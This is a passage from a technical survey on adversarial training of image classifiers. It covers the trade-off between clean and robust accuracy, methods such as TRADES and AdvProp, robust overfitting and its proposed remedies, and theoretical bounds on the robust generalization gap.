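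### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that too little data can cause the loss of clean accuracy, even when a perfect robust model exists and every altered example has the right label. They use linear regression with more weights than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

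Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), so the weight on x₁ is wrong. If we add an altered example, (1, 1, 0), whose true output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ is now closer to its correct value, but the weight on x₂, which is irrelevant, has risen from 0 to 0.5.

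If the features are uncorrelated and λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂, the clean errors are

$$\text{ordinary: }\lambda_1\qquad\qquad\text{with the altered example: }\tfrac14\lambda_1+\tfrac14\lambda_2$$

The extra example increases the clean error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. One more correct example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all three weights and reduce the error to zero.

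If image classifiers behave similarly, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 fell as they added labelled images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model is first trained on labelled images and then used to label a large collection of unlabelled ones. A second model trains on both the original images and the newly labelled ones, with one loss on the clean versions and another on the altered versions. Training on the first model's labels keeps the second model's predictions close to the first's on typical images. They prove that, in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's.

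They used 500,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy. However, an ordinary model trained with the same extra images, which is the fair comparison, was still 4.6 points more accurate.

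For rotations and shifts, training on the worst of ten transformations gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, so there was no loss. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy to 95.8%.

Unlimited data do not always remove the trade-off. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied an adversary that may move the whole input distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε. For linear regression with squared error, they prove that

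$$\text{worst-case error}=\big(\sqrt{\text{clean error}}+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|\big)^2$$

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Reducing the worst-case error therefore favours smaller weights than accuracy alone would. Suppose that y is x plus noise, that both have variance 1, and that the model predicts θx. The most accurate weight is θ = 1, with a clean error of 1 and, for ε = 0.5, a worst-case error of 2.25. The weight that is best against the adversary is about 0.42, with errors of 1.33 and 1.87. Without the noise, θ = 1 would minimise both. Mehrabi and colleagues also found a classification problem in which one model is best by both measures, so the trade-off depends on the noise, the task and the way one measures distance.

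### Weighing the two errors with TRADES

A trainer can also control the balance directly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

*robust error = clean error + boundary error*

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that the adversary can push across its decision boundary. A model with 87% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy has a clean error of 13% and a boundary error of 40%.

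Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The second is a consistency penalty, like those in the previous section, on the difference between the predictions for x and for an altered version x′. To produce x′, the adversary searches for the permitted change that alters the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. The second term is low even if the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions, so only the first term rewards correct predictions. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

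The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean error and robust error. In an extreme case, inputs lie on a line and the labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. A small weight leads to the first classifier and a large weight to the second.

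Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight adds more robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost when the weight is low. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points and added 11.2 points of robust accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 points and added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy. *ExGrad* (2026) later reported the same trade-off at high weights, where raising the weight from 3 to 9 reduced clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and increased accuracy under a 20-step attack from 50.23% to 53.12%.

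In the original experiments on a wider network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for plain adversarial training. But part of its advantage may be that it makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy convenient to adjust. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that plain adversarial training achieves comparable trade-offs if the trainer just changes the radius.

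### When adversarial examples raise clean accuracy

In some experiments, training on adversarial examples improved clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation causes part of the usual loss in clean accuracy. This common component rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a network that normalises them together uses a mean and variance that suit neither.

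Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack them, using the second set of layers.
2. Calculate the loss on the clean images with the main layers.
3. Calculate the loss on the adversarial images with the second set.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

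After training, the network keeps only the main layers. The adversarial images influence it through the shared weights but do not distort the statistics it applies to ordinary photographs. AugMax, described in the previous section, borrows this idea.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network at the time, by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier models misclassified them. Xie and colleagues found larger benefits in bigger networks. An even larger version reached 85.5% on ImageNet, then the best result without extra data. The ImageNet reference model in *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of the clean accuracy that robust networks give up, now has 93.58% clean accuracy, so a 0.7-point gain on a 2019 network is weak evidence of what AdvProp would add today.

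The method also takes more computation, about seven times as much per update as ordinary training when the attack has five steps. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) limited AdvProp to the same total computation as ordinary training, which allowed only 15 epochs, and AdvProp's performance fell severely. A user with seven times the computation available should first check what a longer ordinary run or a larger network would achieve.

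Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. With few examples, the adversarially trained networks did better on clean test images, most clearly on MNIST. The altered images acted as extra data, from which the network learned that small pixel changes do not affect the label. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy.

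This seems to contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, who saw the loss of clean accuracy shrink with more data. They describe a theoretical study by Min and others that may reconcile the two results. With a weak adversary, the loss first grows with the number of examples, then falls and eventually disappears, but if the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer, the loss remains however much data there is. The two experiments may have covered different parts of the same curve, although the theory concerns simple models and Min and others tested it only on simulated data. A user with a few hundred labelled images has reason to try a small radius but should not expect the benefit to last as the collection grows.

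### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and finds that the robust ones still lose substantial clean accuracy at the usual radius. Their clean accuracy is 82% to 94%, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 27% to 64%. On ImageNet, with the smaller radius of 4/255, the robust networks have 50% to 84% clean accuracy.

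Hou and Liu show how the loss of clean accuracy changes with the training radius. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several radii and attacked each network with a 20-step search.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
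| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 43.10% |
| Random, from 0 to 8/255 | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 39.21% |
| Random, with the radius as an input | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 45.16% |

A radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, and one of 8/255 lowered it by 11.0. The loss at a small radius also depends on the dataset. At 1/255, it was 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

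Training at random perturbation radii, rather than a fixed radius of 8/255, raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 3.9 points.

The last row is Hou and Liu's own method, the Threat Conditional Network. It draws a radius for each training update, with extra probability on zero, and feeds that radius to the network, where a small added component uses it to rescale and shift the features. One set of weights can then behave like an ordinary model at radius zero and like a robust one at 8/255. But the 93.85% and the 45.16% come from different settings, and the user has to choose a setting before the image arrives, without knowing the radius of any attack. Fog has no such radius. For distribution shift, the method would be most useful if the user could detect a change in conditions and adjust the setting on shifted validation data. The method also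 did badly in one test, where a wide network on Tiny-ImageNet scored 21.82% under attack at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained at that radius alone.

Another approach varies the radius between images. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified the training images that the model classified correctly but could misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. Reducing the alterations to these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the alterations to the remaining images destroyed much of the robustness. They conclude that full-strength alterations to images near the decision boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything useful.

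Their method, RAAT, uses weaker alterations for those images. It also trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of two altered images matches the same blend of its predictions for the unaltered versions. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide network, clean | Wide network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
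| Plain adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improved both figures over plain adversarial training by about a point at most. The larger network added around 4 points to each, so model size mattered more than the choice of method. Recent methods have also brought only small gains at a fixed model size. In a second comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, on a variant of ResNet-18, the leading method from 2023 reached 82.09% clean accuracy and 50.72% under AutoAttack. A 2025 method reached 82.27% and 50.75%, and an enhanced RAAT reached 82.76% and 51.65%. The clean accuracy of all three is more than 12 points below that of Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18.

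Users who start from a pretrained model can try updating fewer of its weights. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that the 5% of a vision transformer's weights that responded most strongly during adversarial training accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Their method updates only these weights and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. On their largest plain transformer, it gave more robustness than full adversarial training under all four attacks they tried. It also beat LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices, by 3.0 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of accuracy under a 20-step attack. The selected weights matter for clean accuracy as well as robustness. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained model reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

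### Choosing an operating point

The right balance depends on how often the model will meet shifted data. Suppose that a share q of its inputs will come from shifted conditions. If worst-case training raises the error on ordinary inputs by c points and lowers it on shifted ones by g points, it reduces the total number of errors when

$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

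Hou and Liu's network lost 2.0 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 1/255. If a user gained 4 points on shifted images at that radius, overall accuracy would rise once more than a third of the inputs were shifted. At 8/255, where the loss was 11.0 points, the same gain would raise overall accuracy only if more than 73% of the inputs were shifted. If mistakes in bad conditions are more serious than others, the user can multiply the gain by how many times more serious they are.

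Published rankings often use other weights. Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. This mean is the accuracy a user would see if an attacker altered half of all inputs. For someone who faces no attacker, accuracy on shifted validation images would be a better second figure.

It makes sense to start with a radius of 1/255 or 2/255, or a small TRADES weight, where a given gain in robustness lowers clean accuracy the least. The user can then increase the setting as long as the weighted error on ordinary and shifted validation images keeps falling. Going beyond the usual radius is rarely worthwhile. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the radius to 10/255 late in training reduced one method's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and improved accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points.

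Users who expect attackers need to compare settings under a strong attack. As the main setting of the method in *ExGrad* rose to 1.2, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose to 59.23%, but clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, both fell. Choosing a setting by the 20-step attack alone would have favoured a model that was worse on the other two measures.

Clean error is also worth comparing class by class before accepting a loss of clean accuracy. A 2-point loss could come from slightly more mistakes in every class, or from misclassifying every image in a class that makes up 2% of the images.

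## The gap between training and test error

An adversarially trained model can fit its training images almost perfectly and still make many errors on new ones. The number of errors depends on whether an attacker alters the new images, so the gap between training and test error needs to be considered separately for unaltered images (the clean gap) and attacked images (the robust gap).

### Both gaps in the same network

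Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, applied adversarial training to a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network fitted the training set almost completely, even under attack. It correctly classified about 87% of clean test images (the paper prints this figure as an error rate) and 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. Error on clean training images cannot exceed error on attacked ones, so it was at most about 3%, compared with about 13% on clean test images.

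| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% to 3% | 13% | 10 to 13 points |
| Robust | 0% to 3% | 53% | about 50 points |

Training on worst-case inputs also left a wider gap between training and test error on clean data than ordinary training usually does, as in the runs by Yang and colleagues. The small-sample experiments of Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this gap can narrow when data are scarce.

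A small robust gap, like a small shift gap, doesn't always mean that a model performs well. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies nearly every attacked image, presumably in the training set as well as the test set, so its robust gap is close to zero. Making the training images harder to fit can also narrow the gap, by raising training error without lowering test error.

On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found about 90% robust test accuracy and a fairly small gap. The gap therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

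### Why robust accuracy needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues explain the robust gap with a simple model of the data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features. Feature i has a normal distribution with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical θᵢ has magnitude about 1. The standard deviation σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).

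The learner estimates θ from n training examples. It multiplies each example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w · x. Each weight equals the true θᵢ plus a random error with standard deviation σ/√n.

With d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every θᵢ equal to 1, the error in each weight after one example is typically six times as large as the true value. Yet on a new example the margin, y(w · x), averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650. It is negative only when it falls more than about 2.7 standard deviations below its average, so clean accuracy is about 99.7%.

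As in the earlier linear example, an adversary that can change each feature by ε reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 48,500. If ε = 0.25, the average margin drops by about 12,100 and becomes negative, and robust accuracy is about 28%. With four training examples, the sum falls to about 25,300, the average margin stays positive, and robust accuracy is about 97%.

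The difference comes from how the errors in the weights add up. On a clean example they multiply random noise, so many of them cancel and their total grows only with √d. The adversary matches the direction of each change to the sign of the weight, even when the weight is wrong, so the errors don't cancel and their total grows with d.

If d increases 16-fold, σ doubles to 12. One example still gives about the same clean accuracy, but the learner now needs 16 examples instead of four to make the weights as precise as before. The number of examples therefore grows with the square root of d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number n needed for robust accuracy satisfies

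$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants c and c′, unless ε is so small that one example is enough. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm of any kind does noticeably better than guessing. Because n depends on ε², halving the radius cuts the requirement to about a quarter.

The result also matters when there is no attacker, because the proof of the lower limit uses a single alteration for each class, and that alteration doesn't depend on the model. A distribution shift that made the same alteration to every example of a class would do as much damage.

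Robust accuracy can take far fewer examples on other kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. But rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any small change, and one example is then enough for robust accuracy. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples robust training needed.

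The d in this model is the number of features with independent noise, not the number of pixels. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any independent features. In *Concave Certificates* (2026), networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images had a larger gap with 196 input values than with 3,136.

### Robust overfitting

Much of the robust gap appears late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against a ten-step attack with a radius of 8/255. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while robust training error kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting.

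They found it on every dataset they tried. In the table, "best" means the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

| Dataset and radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

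On the first three datasets, clean test error fell slightly while robust test error rose by 7 to 8 points, so monitoring clean error alone would miss the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and fluctuated a good deal. For a user who expects a shift but no attacker, it isn't obvious whether the earlier checkpoint, with lower robust error, or the later one, with lower clean error, is better. That user should compare them on shifted validation images.

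The benefit of choosing a good checkpoint can be mistaken for the benefit of a better training method. The reported robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which seemed clearly better than plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training on the same network, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% under the same attack.

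Smoother learning rate schedules didn't stop robust test error from rising when training continued for too long, and their best checkpoints were worse. Beyond a certain width, wider networks had lower robust test error, but the error still rose in every network trained for too long.

### Radius and training time

Robust overfitting gets worse as the radius grows. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared CIFAR-10 training at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. The late decline was severe at the larger radii and much milder at 2/255. This is another reason for a user who faces no attacker to start with a small radius.

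Research on algorithmic stability suggests why. It compares two copies of a model trained from the same starting point on datasets that differ in one example. If the copies always end up nearly the same, no single example has much influence, and the average gap between training and test loss must be small. When the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small, an ordinary update on an example in both datasets never moves the copies further apart. An adversarial update can still move them further apart, because the attack may alter the same image differently when the weights differ slightly.

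Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, add up these movements for convex losses when several machines share the training. For a single machine with N examples, T updates and step size μ, their bound becomes

$$|\text{robust gap in loss}|\ \le\ 2L_w\,\mu T\Big(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon+\frac{L_w}{N}\Big)$$

L_w limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_wx limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. More data shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, which comes from the adversary. In the paper's test with logistic regression, the gap between training and test error grew with both the radius and the number of updates.

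Stopping too early leaves the model undertrained, which adds an error of roughly 1/(μT). Ignoring constants, the sum of the two errors is smallest when μT is about 1/√(ε + 1/N). If ε is much larger than 1/N, quadrupling the radius halves the best training time.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that an earlier bound on the gap by Xing and others doesn't depend on the radius, so it can't account for its effect. A bound by Xiao and others depends on the radius but not on the data distribution. Wang, Liu and Gao's bound also takes account of how much the gradient varies between examples and how good the starting weights are. All three are upper limits, so they allow the gap to grow but don't prove that it must.

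### Three explanations of robust overfitting

Wei and colleagues think that networks lose features that several classes share. Wheels help to distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Early in training, using wheels helps to reduce the training loss. Once the loss is low, the extra score for the wrong class hinders further progress, and the network can reduce its loss more by relying on features that only cars have. This makes it worse at recognising new cars under attack.

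To test this, they measured how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images, and compared these contributions between classes. The overlap between classes grew until epoch 108 of 200, when the network was most robust, and shrank considerably by the end. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, network designs and kinds of perturbation. This evidence is mostly correlational, so the loss of shared features might be a side effect of overfitting that has some other cause.

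Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the gap to memorised noise. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 robust networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust epoch. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network, a wide residual network. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so bad labels can't be the main problem. The smaller networks seem unable to represent the features needed to identify the images.

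If training continues, the network can fit such an image only by memorising accidental details. Lee and Chung prove that, in a two-layer network, these details eventually outweigh the useful features.

One test of the idea used distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predicted probabilities instead of fixed labels. A teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced overfitting in the student, while a teacher saved at the end of training made it worse. Results also varied widely among strong teachers, and students did better when the teacher was uncertain about the images the students couldn't learn. This supports the theory, because confident answers on those images would force the students to memorise them.

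This comes closer to a causal test, since changing the teacher changed the overfitting, but the teachers also differed in other ways. The proof allows only a handful of unlearnable images, whereas about 10% of the training set was unlearnable for ResNet-18. Wide residual networks, which have far fewer unlearnable images, still overfitted by 8 points in Rice and colleagues' experiment.

Dong and others, whose work Wei and colleagues cite, attribute robust overfitting to label noise. An altered picture of a cat may look a little more like a dog, but its training label is still "cat" with complete certainty, so a model that fits the label exactly learns something slightly false.

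Softer labels are known to improve robust accuracy, and Wei and colleagues cite an increase from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10. But all three explanations predict this, because softer labels preserve shared features, reduce memorisation and describe altered images more accurately. Softening the labels only on the unlearnable images would be more informative. If that removed most of the overfitting, it would favour Lee and Chung's explanation over the other two.

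### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. They compared this with several standard ways to reduce overfitting, all on a variant of ResNet-18 with a perturbation radius of 8/255.

| Method | Robust test error at the end | Lowest during training |
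|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

For early stopping, the first column gives the error of the checkpoint chosen using the validation images, which was only 0.2 points higher than that of the best checkpoint. None of the penalties or augmentations did as well as early stopping by the end of training. Stronger weight penalties could remove the overfitting, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training images properly, which narrowed the gap by raising training error.

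Extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier as in the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues, were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. With these images, robust test error varied a lot from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points at the end of training, so validation images are still needed to choose a good checkpoint. The 40.2% is slightly optimistic because it comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

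If no suitable unlabelled images exist, a diffusion model can generate some. It starts from random pixels and removes noise step by step until an image appears. With enough generated images, the network trains on each one only a few times and has less opportunity to memorise it. But a generator trained only on source images can't be expected to produce images typical of the target distribution.

Adversarial weight perturbation extends the worst-case search to the model's weights. After finding the altered images, the method searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss on those images. It calculates the gradient at the changed weights, then applies the update to the original ones. This is intended to reach weights around which the loss is flat. Wei and colleagues list such flatness methods among the remedies for robust overfitting. The extra pass through the network adds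 only about 9% to the computation needed for training with a ten-step attack.

Some methods instead target what the network overfits to. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the background lowers a robust network's accuracy on some ImageNet classes and raises it on others. Their method therefore estimates whether the background helps for each image, and corrects the scores only as much as necessary. They report a significantly smaller robust gap on CIFAR and ImageNet.

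### When more data widens the distance from ordinary models

More training data usually narrows the gap between a model's training and test error, but it doesn't always bring a robust model's test performance closer to an ordinary model's. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and others that this difference in test performance can grow as the training set grows. The proof covers simple Gaussian and binary data, with a limit on how much each input feature can be changed.

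A model with one feature shows when this happens. Let the feature have a mean of y and a standard deviation of 4, and let the model choose a weight w between −1 and 1 to make its average training margin as large as possible. If m is the average of yx over the training examples, ordinary training maximises wm and sets w to +1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of m. Worst-case training maximises

$$wm-\varepsilon|w|$$

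and makes the same choice only if m is larger than ε in absolute size. Otherwise it sets w to zero and ignores the feature. The table shows how far the robust model's expected clean margin falls below the ordinary model's. The largest possible clean margin is 1.

| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

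The two columns match the predictions of Min and others, described earlier, for weak and strong adversaries. More data helps the ordinary model first, and the robust model catches up only if ε is below the feature's true mean of 1. When ε is above 1, more data makes the robust model more likely to ignore the feature, so collecting more data is a poor way to compensate for a radius that is too large.

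### When fitting the training set does no harm

Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits its training data perfectly and still has a low test error. Ordinary neural networks often overfit in this way. Two theoretical results from 2026 show that a perfect fit greatly increases robust error, while another shows that robust error stays low. Label noise explains much of the difference between these results.

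Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study a task in which each training value is the true value plus random noise. They consider every method that fits all the training values to within δ, however it works. Compared with the best possible robust error, such a method pays an extra cost of at least the order of

$$\text{average over inputs of}\quad \mathbb{E}\max_i\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2$$

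Here ξᵢ is the noise in training value i, the maximum covers the training points within the adversary's reach, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

A model can fit noisy training values exactly with very narrow spikes, which an ordinary test input almost never hits, so clean error can stay low. But an adversary can move the input onto the worst spike nearby. More training data puts more spikes within the adversary's range, so robust error can increase with the size of the training set. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. This effect disappears if the model leaves training errors about as large as the noise, as early stopping may do.

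Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary training of very wide networks, using a standard approximation of how such networks learn. With early stopping, the worst-case squared error shrinks as fast as any method allows, in proportion to

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

where r is the adversary's radius and s measures the smoothness of the true function. More data reduces only the second term. If training continues until the network fits every value, the worst-case error grows without limit.

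In the more favourable result, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, assume that every label is correct. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains a signal for the class while the others contain random noise. They prove that adversarial training of a simplified transformer can bring robust training loss close to zero and keep robust test error below

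$$\exp\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖μ‖ the strength of the signal, τ the radius and C a constant. The number of training images times SNR² must be large enough, and the radius must be smaller than the signal. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In experiments with 2 to 22 artificial training examples, accuracy rose from low to high about where the theory predicts. Rice and colleagues measured an 8-point decline for their CIFAR-10 network, so overfitting was not benign in that case. Lee and Chung's unlearnable images may be one reason, since they contain no usable signal for a smaller network.

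### How much the size of the network matters

The law of robustness, due to Bubeck and Sellke, says how large a network must be to fit noisy data smoothly. If a model with p parameters fits n examples of dimension d more closely than the noise justifies, its steepest slope must be at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{nd/p}$$

A network whose outputs change only slowly as its inputs change needs about nd parameters to fit n training examples with d dimensions each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so the network would need roughly 154 million parameters if every pixel value counted as a separate dimension. The original proof assumes tightly concentrated data and weights of limited size.

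Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. Peter (2026) proves the law for data with heavier tails in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, though the bound is slightly weaker in some cases. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit can't simply be dropped for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, which also need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions. In each case a large network is necessary but may not be sufficient, which is consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that wider networks do better but still overfit.

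General bounds on the robust gap do less to explain why it is so wide. A bound by Xiao and others, which *S2O* (2026) restates, grows in proportion to B + ε, where B is the greatest length of an input. For CIFAR-10, B is about 55 and the usual radius corresponds to a perturbation length of at most 1.7. For a network with given weights, the adversary therefore raises the main term of the bound by about 3%, but the measured robust gap is several times the clean gap. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the gap by the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution. Without further assumptions, that distance shrinks extremely slowly for images as the sample grows, as do the radii discussed earlier.

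More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law of robustness to the robust gap through a short argument. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, R the clean squared error on the training set, ρ the radius and L the model's steepest slope. Within the radius, a prediction can move by at most Lρ, so robust training error is at most (√R + Lρ)². Robust test error can't be lower than clean test error, which can't be lower than σ². Therefore

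$$\text{robust gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\rho\big)^2$$

If σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. Doubling the radius ρ reduces this lower bound to 0.09. The bound falls only because it allows for a higher training error, so the test error may not have improved.

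## Setting up a fair test on shifted data

The shift gap can also narrow simply because a model gets worse. To judge whether worst-case training has really helped, a user has to compare it with ordinary training on both kinds of data:

1. Set aside a shifted test set with the same classes as the ordinary one, and leave it alone until the end.
2. Train an ordinary model with the same network, starting weights and standard augmentation, for long enough to reach its best accuracy.
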